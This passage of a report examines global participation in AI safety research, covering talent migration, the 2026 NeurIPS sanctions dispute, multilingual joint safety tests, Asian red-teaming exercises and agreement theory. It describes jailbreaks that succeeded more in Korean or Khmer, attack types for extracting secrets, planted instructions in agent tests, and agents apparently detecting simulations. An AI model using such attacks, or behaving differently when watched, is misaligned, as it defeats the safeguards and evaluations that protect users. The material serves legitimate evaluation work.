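India's figure covers only people who publish at NeurIPS, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the country's AI graduates leave. Moving to a rich laboratory makes it easier to publish at the conference, and someone who stays in Chennai and tests medical chatbots may never appear in the sample. The data also have categories only for nine countries, Europe and everyone else, which are too coarse to show the losses of most Global Majority countries. They cover AI research generally rather than safety research.

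A researcher who emigrates may do more safety research abroad, but the home country loses a teacher and a potential supervisor. Okolo and Raji argue that higher salaries and better resources elsewhere make it hard for institutions in the Global Majority to keep local talent or attract outsiders.

China has had the clearest success at keeping its graduates. The share of its researchers in the study who worked at home rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Ma and Yang suggest that the likely reasons are a booming domestic AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Few countries could build a comparable industry. China has been less successful at attracting people from elsewhere with special visas and research grants, according to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. For every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one American-educated researcher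 works in China.

Researchers who have already settled abroad seldom return. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a study of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later. Such figures may not yet reflect recent American visa restrictions and research cuts, because many of these researchers chose where to live long before these changes.

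The UN panel's suggested remedies include regional AI residencies and joint doctoral programmes between leading universities and partners elsewhere. A joint doctorate would give students a supervisor and a reason to return home, but it could also help them find a job abroad.

### English as the working language

Okolo and Raji point out that many top universities with AI degrees are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that many of the courses are in English. A student without good English therefore faces a language barrier before writing a first paper. Later, the student has to read the literature, answer reviewers and speak at conferences in a second or third language. Work published only in Portuguese or Chinese can go unread abroad.

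The UN panel reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages, that AI models and tests cover only a small fraction of them, and that over 1,000 have the social and digital foundations for proper inclusion. These are the best available numbers, but they don't measure the time scientists lose.

Translation is the obvious remedy, but even the UN has provided it only in part. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A Spanish-speaking scientist can read the panel's conclusions in Spanish but must check the evidence in English or French. NeurIPS now asks authors for plain-language summaries of accepted papers (NeurIPS newsletter, 2026). These may help readers with limited English, but they give authors with limited English more to write.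 AI translation probably helps both groups with written work, though less with live discussion.

### Visas and conference cities

AI researchers meet collaborators and employers at conferences. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) says that scholars from the Global South often face expensive and complicated visa and travel arrangements, because most conferences take place in the Global North. It recommends that conferences stop requiring attendance for publication, since authors of good enough papers can otherwise lose the publication because they can't get a visa.

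Visa refusal statistics alone don't give the number of scientists kept away, because people may not apply if they expect a refusal or can't pay for the flight.

NeurIPS has tried to spread out its 2026 meeting by using three sites for the first time, with the main one in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. It accepted 102 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). All but a handful of the organisers got their first choice of city. Judging by the acceptance rates, organisers proposed about twice as many workshops for Sydney as for either of the other cities.

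Three sites give researchers a choice of three visa systems, which should help someone whom the United States would turn away. But all three cities are in rich countries, so this helps much less if a researcher can't afford a long flight or the hotel. Letting authors publish without attending would help more researchers, although they would still miss the conversations.

### Sanctions, export controls and the NeurIPS dispute

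On 23 March 2026 the Californian foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's authors. The foundation wrote that US law forbade it to provide services to people representing sanctioned institutions, so the conference couldn't review or publish their papers. The handbook linked to a US government sanctions database. Baptista reports in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* that the rule effectively banned companies such as Huawei, a previous sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

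Such restrictions already existed, but *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reports that organisers had usually dealt with them case by case after accepting a paper. The 2026 handbook applied them before anyone read the work. Peer review itself may have been legal even before then. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the US Treasury said in 2004 that standard peer review was permissible, but that substantially rewriting or co-authoring a paper with a sanctioned party might not be.

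Chinese scientific societies responded within days:

- On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list.
- On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list and urged a similar boycott.
- On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific professionals, stopped taking applications for money to attend. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) also said that papers accepted that year would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its projects.

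CAST made one exception, continuing to recognise the papers' influence if Chinese national societies evaluated them. But it also accused the organisers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

The conference narrowed its exclusion four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said it had mistakenly linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to follow, which it blamed on a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. The link now leads to a list of people and companies under US sanctions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. NeurIPS still accepts work only from "compliant" institutions and individuals.

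The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept its position on NeurIPS papers even after the apology. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair at the conference, said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home and hurt their careers. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive is easy to understand. American sanctions started the dispute, but the later pressure on these scientists came from China.

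Other American rules apply beyond a single conference. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the foundation, a major public funder of research, is moving from case-by-case approval to a complete ban on projects with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees. In October the US Department of Defense announced that the universities concerned had dealt with the ties it had found between them and institutions on a separate list. China's commerce ministry replied that such measures force American institutions into "taking sides", according to *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

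Researchers also avoid contacts that remain legal. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said he now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The same article cites Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that the AI partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019. She tracked the share of joint publications, which can fall while their number rises, so her finding is compatible with the growth in joint papers up to 2021.

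Chinese rules also restrict movement. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) that Beijing can bar citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls and threaten national industrial or technological security. This gives researchers who are unsure what counts as a violation a reason not to travel abroad.

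Export controls on chips work more slowly than a ban on papers. They make experiments more expensive, though some groups get around them by using uncontrolled chips, renting computing time in the cloud, or smuggling. A small safety group lacks a large company's money and legal department, so it can't get around the controls as easily, and controls aimed at powerful developers may hurt it more. Both governments defend their restrictions on security grounds, and exemptions for safety research would have to address those concerns.

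### Agendas set before newcomers arrive

Researchers who have a visa, a grant and a model to test may still find that others have already chosen the research questions. In Latin America, mainstream discussion of AI focuses on bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign models, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Debate about existential risk is only beginning there, and people disagree about whether it belongs in the regional discussion.

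If a funder asks for proposals on the risk of losing control of frontier models, a group in Bogotá that studies errors in automated welfare decisions can describe its project in the funder's terms, change the project, or not apply. None of these choices changes what the funder asks for. A funder who considers catastrophic risks the most urgent has good reason to ask for work on them, and some Latin American researchers share that view. The group would have more influence if the funder consulted it before writing the call for proposals.

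Invitations can also keep scientists out, because organisers tend to invite people they know from previous events. Envoy's *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an opinion piece, describes a "collaboration penalty" for researchers from poorer countries. In fields such as AI safety, it attributes the penalty less to money than to compliance rules, governance and control of the agenda. It does not measure these causes separately, and the cost of agent tests suggests that money matters more than it allows. Its proposals include joint projects led by institutions at different levels of development and regional centres that set their own research agendas.

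The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is a recent effort by research institutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America to evaluate AI's effects in local languages and conditions. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* reports that organisations at the network's launch promised work on multilingual tests, tools for reporting incidents, and investment in infrastructure. Members can choose their own research questions, but they will still need developers' cooperation to test more of a closed model than customers can see.

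## Whether wider participation improves the science

Scientists who can't take part in AI safety research lose opportunities, but whether the research also suffers is a separate question. People who think it does usually argue that safety tests contain their writers' assumptions about language, law and culture, which researchers from the same few countries share and so don't notice. Some failures would therefore stay hidden until people from elsewhere do the testing.

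### Assumptions built into tests

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that popular benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE rely on American law, politics and culture. She also objects to using the American bar exam to measure models, and suggests adding Thailand's medical licensing exam and school exams from West Africa and Brazil. Most of her examples concern what models know, and gaps in that knowledge affect safety only when someone relies on a wrong answer.

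A joint test by government-backed institutes from eight countries and the EU provides more direct evidence. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the institutes translated existing safety prompts into nine languages. One prompt was based on the assumption that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was under copyright. But the Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016. A grader who followed the original test would therefore fail a model for helping someone copy the poem in Canada, even though doing so is legal there.

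The automated grader, a third model that scored the answers, missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. Refusals in English usually began with "I cannot", but those in Farsi often explained the problem first, perhaps because a flat refusal can seem rude.

Part of the test came from a Japanese data set, so some of the test's assumptions were Japanese. When asked in Telugu about a man from Yokohama, one model produced an incoherent biography of a film star.

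*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites an older finding that image classifiers trained on two large, mostly American and European data sets recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than American ones. It also cites India, where people often share devices, so a single record may describe several people. This distorts measures of fairness designed with Western data in mind.

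### Whether researchers from one place think alike

It is harder to show that researchers from the same country overlook the same things. In a proper experiment, teams from different countries would each design a test for the same model, and researchers would then compare what each team left out.

The closest evidence comes from a regional red-teaming exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised in 2024. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes workshops in which experts from nine Asian countries chose the biases that most concerned them in their own countries. India's experts added caste to the common list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Thailand's experts ranked national identity first, while Vietnam's chose geography.

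However, many of the concerns were the same everywhere. Participants from several countries described stereotypes of women as homemakers and of rural people as unsophisticated, which a team from almost anywhere could have thought of. Outsiders might more easily omit caste or test for it badly.

People from one country also disagree with each other. Vij and colleagues report that four Korean reviewers sometimes differed sharply over the same answer, and that individual reviewers changed their minds when they looked again. Some languages had only one annotator per country, and one person can't represent a national view.

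### What the joint tests found

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into rarely used languages made GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, less likely to refuse them. That result is now dated, and later tests cover more languages and kinds of harm. The institutes first tested chat models, then agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

| | Chat test | Agent test |
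| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Two open-weight | One closed, one open-weight |
| Languages, including English | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share of acceptable answers or passed tasks, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between human and automated graders | Up to 18.9% | 15–41% |

The chat test used Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Its prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (trying to get around a model's safeguards). More than 6,000 of the prompts were newly translated. Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable, and their judgement overrode the automated grader's.

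The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

The Korean results are among the clearest. In 127 cases, a jailbreak worked in either Korean or English but not both, because the model answered differently in the two languages. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. If the two languages were equally safe, chance would almost never produce so uneven a split. The attacks resemble one another, so the 127 cases are not fully independent, but the gap is still large.

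The Canadian institute compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers and found 21 in which only the English answer was acceptable. When asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised the English speaker to stay away and report it, but advised the Farsi speaker to talk to the neighbour. The models refused requests for defence secrets in both languages, but in Farsi they then recommended sharing such information through messaging apps like Telegram. The automated grader accepted these answers.

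The comparison also found a weakness in English on privacy, where one model scored about 8% lower than in its best other language and the other model about 14% lower. An English-only test would have produced the same English scores, but nobody would have had reason to think they were low.

Disagreement with the automated grader arose most often when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, because the grader often counted the warning as enough. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), so it can be high even in a language with plenty of digital text.

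These results come from one run per language, with few annotators and translations of uneven quality. They are also fairly old, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account of the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025. The findings show where to look for problems in current models, but not how large those problems are.

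### Agents show no clear pattern by language

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the agent test, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it. To pass a harmless task, it had to avoid leaking information and ignore any malicious instructions planted in the material it read.

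The pass rates were far lower than in the chat test, but they reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools. Technical failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean that an agent did harm in the other 77% of tasks.

English came out slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because one of the two models did better in it. The researchers found no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk. With so few tasks, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. For a pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

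1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

So the true rate could be about eight percentage points higher or lower, even before allowing for errors in translation and grading. Translation was particularly difficult because a name changed in a task also had to change in the agent's software tools. Some tools failed because the names didn't match.

Language made a clearer difference to the grading. One automated grader disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The highest rates were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than humans, but stricter in Mandarin. Some disagreements were over hard cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Others were plain mistakes by the graders, both of which treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

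Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten of its own on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. An African institute therefore helped choose what to test, although ten tasks are too few to show whether it noticed risks the other authors missed.

### Red-teaming in Asia

Singapore's 2024 exercise brought together 54 experts, mostly in language and culture, from nine countries. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA asked the experts to behave like ordinary users and flag biased answers. Annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

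One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. Nothing in the dialogue is openly offensive, and a reader who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes could easily miss the problem.

Annotators accepted as biased 49.2% of the 829 answers flagged in English and 67.2% of the 1,380 flagged in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though Mandarin and Hindi were exceptions. But the percentages cover only answers flagged by participants, so they don't give the share of all answers that were biased. Also, at the event, IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language. If the IMDA staff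 missed some stereotypes from other countries, the English figure would be too low.

A second exercise in January 2026 had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether chat applications would reveal secret information. It used two fairly small models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION built on it. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

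| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual wording or choice of language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Unusual text format | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social or cultural pressure | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Misleading context | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The large difference is in the second row. The last row shows almost no difference, and social pressure worked better in English. Everyone faced the same seven challenges in both English and a regional language, so anyone who began in English already knew something about what worked when they switched. This could also help explain the most striking case in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), in which a participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English but only one simple question in Khmer.

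One result is harder to explain by practice. Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness in the Vietnamese applications, but the same approach worked less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A developer that fixes a problem in one language can't assume the fix protects the others.

### Three objections

These findings could all be correct and still be marginal. Only a few developers have the most important knowledge about frontier models, such as how they trained them and the results of their private tests. More outside testers won't change this, and the institutes and IMDA relied largely on open-weight models well behind the frontier.

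This objection is strong for research that needs private information or access to a model's internal workings, but much weaker for failures that appear in ordinary answers. An engineer can know everything about a model's training and still not recognise the stereotype in the prison dialogue. Developers also seem to find some value in outside testing, since model companies agreed to take part in the 2024 exercise and Google supported the one in 2026.

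Another objection is that many alignment problems, meaning failures to make a system pursue the aims its designers intended, are the same in every country. Some agents in the joint test seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, which is a problem because an agent that detects this may behave differently in real use. Researchers could study this problem equally well in Ottawa or Nairobi. South Korea's institute ran extra tests showing that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. This work was useful but didn't require any knowledge of Korea.

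Many AI safety problems are the same everywhere, but the methods used to study them may not work equally well in every language. Researchers increasingly use models to grade other models because people can't read every answer. If the grader's errors vary by language, a method that looks reliable in English may fail in another language, so someone who knows that language has to check the grader's results.

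The third objection is that developers can buy what they need. A company can pay Telugu speakers to translate prompts and grade answers without giving anyone in India a say in its research. Rich countries can also find many of the speakers they need at home. Canada's institute did the work in Cantonese and Farsi without an institute from Hong Kong or Iran.

Paid work can close much of the gap in data, but it works best when the buyer already knows what to ask and workers are free to say that the question is wrong. In the joint test, the Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines and accepted an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because the answer included a warning. The annotator also recorded that the rule seemed questionable. A contractor paid only for labels would have had nowhere to record that objection.

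A company could invite such criticism from its contractors, so the benefit comes from people being free to challenge a test, wherever they work. Emigrants can't always replace people who still live in their home country. The Canadian team set the Cantonese prompts in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made the Eliot prompt invalid.

### Inclusion without power

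Chan and colleagues argue that inclusion through data work or foreign laboratories changes little unless the power to lead AI development also shifts. Data labellers do repetitive work for low pay, often without knowing its purpose, and gain few skills that would let them move into research. Workers at the labelling company Samasource earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019.

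Chan and colleagues find a similar imbalance in corporate laboratories. Although 68% of the 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were outside the United States, 68% of the staff worked in the country. Only four of the laboratories were in Africa. Companies also tended to open laboratories where a technology industry already existed, and often brought in directors from elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore want local people in senior management and public investment in domestic AI development, following the industrial policy that helped South Korea. They acknowledge that such policies can fail without enough skilled people, infrastructure and capable government.

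Their main concern is inequality, and a fairer distribution of profits wouldn't by itself improve a safety test. But their argument does apply to the science when someone decides what to test and what counts as a failure. In the joint chat test, Singapore's institute ran the tests and wrote the annotation guide, while the others mainly translated prompts, graded answers and analysed the results for their languages. Kenya's ten fraud tasks in the later exercise went slightly beyond that role.

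The red-teaming exercise is a partial counterexample to Chan and colleagues' argument. India's experts put caste on the list without gaining any power over Meta or Anthropic, so inclusion can improve a test without shifting power. The argument is stronger about what happens after the test, because those experts can't make a developer fix what they find.

### Where breadth helps

Wider participation demonstrably helps with questions that require knowledge of a language or place. People with this knowledge found unsafe Farsi answers that an automated grader had accepted, a prompt that made no sense under Canadian law, and a stereotype hidden in three names. The evidence is strongest for checking safeguards and automated graders in particular languages, and for deciding what counts as bias in a particular society. It supports including people with the right knowledge more than having a representative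 from every country.

Automated grading of agents clearly needs checking in each language, but the joint test was too small and had too many technical failures to show whether the agents themselves are less safe in some languages than in others.

The claim that wider international participation improves research on models' internal workings, deception or loss of human control has been argued but not demonstrated. More researchers would probably bring more ideas and repeat more experiments, but they would not have to come from more countries to do so.

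## Whether wider participation leads to agreements that hold

Governments may have political reasons to include more countries even where doing so would not improve the science. An agreement on AI safety holds if the countries that matter join it, follow it, and stay when following it becomes burdensome. Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Adan argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that rich countries underrate how much such an agreement depends on other countries. Podar, Baffour and colleagues made a similar case before the Paris summit in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by youth advocates from nine countries. They argued that wider participation leaves fewer places with weak rules, makes agreements more legitimate, and draws attention to harms that rich countries overlook.

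### Places with weak rules

When AI rules differ between countries, companies can move risky work to the countries with the lightest rules. Podar and colleagues compare this to the toxic waste trade of the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws. That trade led to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste. They also cite Chinese infant formula contaminated with melamine, which affected the health of more than 300,000 children in 2008 and led 24 countries to impose bans.

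These examples support different conclusions. The waste went to countries with weak laws, so those countries had to be part of the solution. The formula came from a large producing country, and how well that country policed its own factories mattered most. Frontier AI currently resembles the formula, since companies in a few countries make it and everyone else imports it.

Adan gives an example in which many more countries matter. Software for designing biological molecules needs little computing power, so people in many countries may already be able to build dangerous tools. If just one country fails to stop someone from publishing a tool that helps people make biological weapons, the whole world could suffer.

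Bringing all these countries into an agreement takes time. Ten countries have 45 two-way relationships among them, while the 193 members of the UN have 18,528. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* cites this growth in relationships as one reason cooperation is harder in larger groups. Countries can simplify the process by negotiating in blocs, but the Global Majority isn't a single bloc. Researchers at Fudan University sort the Global South into four types. Most African Union members, for example, put development first, while India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia want technological and regulatory autonomy.

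Delays have already occurred at the UN, whose members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 but did not appoint its experts until February 2026. By comparison, scientists produced the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report six months after the Bletchley summit, in a process run by the British government.

Vague wording weakens the argument for wider participation more than delay does, because a rule that requires nothing closes no gaps, even if every country adopts it. The economist Scott Barrett writes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that negotiators had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to persuade countries to join. According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), the New Delhi Declaration stresses that everyone should share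 in AI's benefits, but this principle would not stop a company from moving risky work abroad.

A smaller group wouldn't necessarily have agreed on firmer rules. The small group that signed the leaders' texts in Seoul made no binding commitments either, and any group that includes the United States will probably make none while the US government rejects global governance of AI.

### Legitimacy and the reasons countries comply

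Podar and colleagues warn that countries may dismiss rules made without the Global South as Western-centric or neo-colonial, and then ignore them. Adan argues that governments are more likely to stay involved if they feel valued at the start.

The argument that wider participation leads to agreements that hold is stronger than the precedents cited for it. Adan cites two agreements led by major economies, one on foreign investment and one on counterfeit goods, which she says seemingly faltered because they excluded other countries. But opposition inside rich countries mattered too. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Podar and colleagues cite the Global Compact for Migration, which lost support when several countries, including the United States, withdrew, even though all UN members could take part in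 negotiating it. The compact shows that agreements need broad support, but also that letting every country negotiate isn't enough to secure it.

Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties, described by Anomaly (2009) in *Book Review*, helps explain why agreements hold. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries. More than 150 others could benefit without doing anything, and the wealthy countries had no assurance that their efforts would be enough. Anomaly adds that Montreal was much cheaper to follow, because the chemicals it restricted had inexpensive substitutes.

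There is no world government to force countries to keep their promises, so each country must find it worthwhile to stay in an agreement. Legitimacy can help, but the Montreal Protocol also had penalties and low costs. Making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance could play a similar role to the protocol's trade sanctions. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals, but theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026) describes membership as conditional on geopolitical alignment. That condition rewards countries for their alignment, whether or not they develop AI safely.

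Adan also warned that exclusion would leave room for rival coalitions, especially one led by China. In July 2026, Xi Jinping presented a new Chinese-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South. By then the summits had grown to include most of the world's large countries, and the UN had held a dialogue open to all its members. So wider participation did not prevent a rival body, perhaps because attending a summit does not give a country more access to chips.

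### Overlooked harms and added demands

Countries with different economies notice different dangers. Podar and colleagues give the example of the mobile banking service M-PESA, which lifted 194,000 Kenyan households (about 2%) out of poverty but also exposed people to fraud and opaque pricing. Policymakers who have dealt with such trade-offs may anticipate similar problems with AI.

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues describe six dangers for the Global South, which they define as excluding China and Singapore. These are economic decline, worse armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't act on human values. The economy could decline because companies that moved telemarketing and computer support to poorer countries could automate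 the work and bring it back to their own countries. A group of rich countries might not call this a safety problem, and some of its members would gain from it. But catastrophe caused by AI is already a central concern of frontier safety research, so wider participation need not displace it.

Each added concern gives governments another thing to agree on. Besides safety institutes and tests for language bias, Podar and colleagues want AI to be used to meet the UN's development goals, and they want a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. A government that was willing to share test results might refuse if it also had to give up autonomous weapons. Agendas can also shift. At the UN's dialogue in Geneva, participants discussed risks arising from the technological gap between countries, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

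One way to judge such a demand is to ask whether the agreement would work without it. Joint testing can work without a weapons moratorium, but not very well without tests in local languages. A poor country may need money for its institute before it can take part, so a demand for that money may be relevant even if it seems unrelated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests attracting members to an international safety project by letting them jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

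### Starting small and expanding later

Adan, who favours early inclusion, also sets out the case for small-group cooperation. Small groups of similar countries agree faster, and companies in only a few countries build the systems that create most of the risk. Rules can also spread to other countries later. Many governments have copied or borrowed from the EU's data protection law, and the plan for a global minimum tax began in the OECD and the G20 and then expanded to more than 130 countries.

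The usual reply is that countries that join late have no say in the rules. Adan worries that early agreements will lock in a description of the problem that other countries can't accept. For instance, a poorer country may see an agreement focused on stopping the spread of dangerous technology as an obstacle to its development.

The tax plan shows that many countries will join a plan that others began, but the number of members doesn't show whether they had a real choice or will comply. The data protection law is a different kind of precedent because a country that copies a law can change the parts it dislikes, which is usually impossible when joining an existing agreement.

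Podar and colleagues suggest consulting absent governments after each summit. This would take little effort, but sending those governments a draft before the summit would take only slightly more and would give them some influence.

Other proposals combine a broad agreement with narrower ones. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would set out shared principles and a decision-making process, then add protocols on the most urgent problems. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly proposes one instrument with annexes that governments can negotiate and implement. Under either proposal, all countries could help write the principles while a few worked on technical details.

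However, only a few countries might write the protocol that contains the most important rules, and countries that joined later would have the same complaint as before. A fixed date for renegotiating each protocol, with new members taking part, would address that complaint better than a promise that they can join later.

### Three ways to combine contributions

How many countries an agreement needs depends partly on how their efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, which are things everyone can use without leaving less for others. A global public good has these properties across borders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish are open to everyone but don't qualify because they can run out. Academic journals don't qualify either, because publishers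 can shut out people who don't pay.

Countries tend to supply too little of a public good because each can benefit from what others pay for, which economists call free riding. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is mostly a public good, although the computing power and experts needed to produce it are not. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if calling AI safety a public good makes it everybody's responsibility, the leading developers and their governments may escape some of theirs.

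*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that a group's result isn't always the sum of its members' contributions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with a city under attack. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to the total. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the smallest contribution counts. If the city has several walls and the defence depends on the highest, only the largest contribution counts.

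Suppose three countries contribute 9, 4 and 1 units of effort, and then one country adds a unit:

| Contributions | Sum | Largest | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 4, 1 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 9, 4, 2 (the last country adds one) | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 10, 4, 1 (the leading country adds one) | 15 | 10 | 1 |

An extra unit from the last country raises the sum by about 7%, leaves the largest contribution unchanged and doubles the smallest. If the smallest contribution determines the result, the extra unit is useful only if it goes toward helping the last country.

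Hirshleifer found that the temptation to free ride does the least damage when the smallest contribution determines the result, more when contributions add up, and the most when only the largest counts. In the first case, a country that lowers everyone's result by contributing less also lowers its own. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

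A complication for AI is that nobody knows how much safety work is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which participants had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did particular harm when success depended on the smallest contribution, because others could not make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success. This is some evidence that summit declarations can help, though breaking a pledge in an experiment saves much less money than breaking one about frontier AI.

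### Testing, discovery and dangerous releases

Blomquist and colleagues apply these ideas to AI safety. They suggest that common assessment standards need the combined efforts of many countries, that a technical breakthrough depends on the best single effort, and that monitoring is only as good as the weakest country's. The table follows them in matching discovery with the best single effort, and extends their scheme to testing coverage and open-weight releases.

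| Task | What counts | What another country adds | Origin of the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing more languages and uses | The sum, minus any overlap | Whatever others haven't tested | Extension |
| Discovering a new safety method | The largest effort | Little, unless it makes the discovery | Blomquist and colleagues |
| Preventing a dangerous open-weight release | The smallest effort among countries where someone could make the release | A great deal if it is one of those countries | Extension |

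Three institutes that test in nine, four and one languages cover fourteen in total only if none of their languages overlap. If the second institute's four languages are all among the first's nine, the three institutes cover at most ten. They therefore need to coordinate, though even a large total doesn't help people whose language none of them tested.

The case for a small group is strongest when the goal is discovery. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett writes that one country or a few can supply goods that depend on the best single effort. But nobody knows in advance who will succeed. If ten independent teams each had a 5% chance of finding a new method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty teams, it would be about 64%. The extra teams could all be in one country, though, and dividing a fixed budget among more teams could lower each one's chances.

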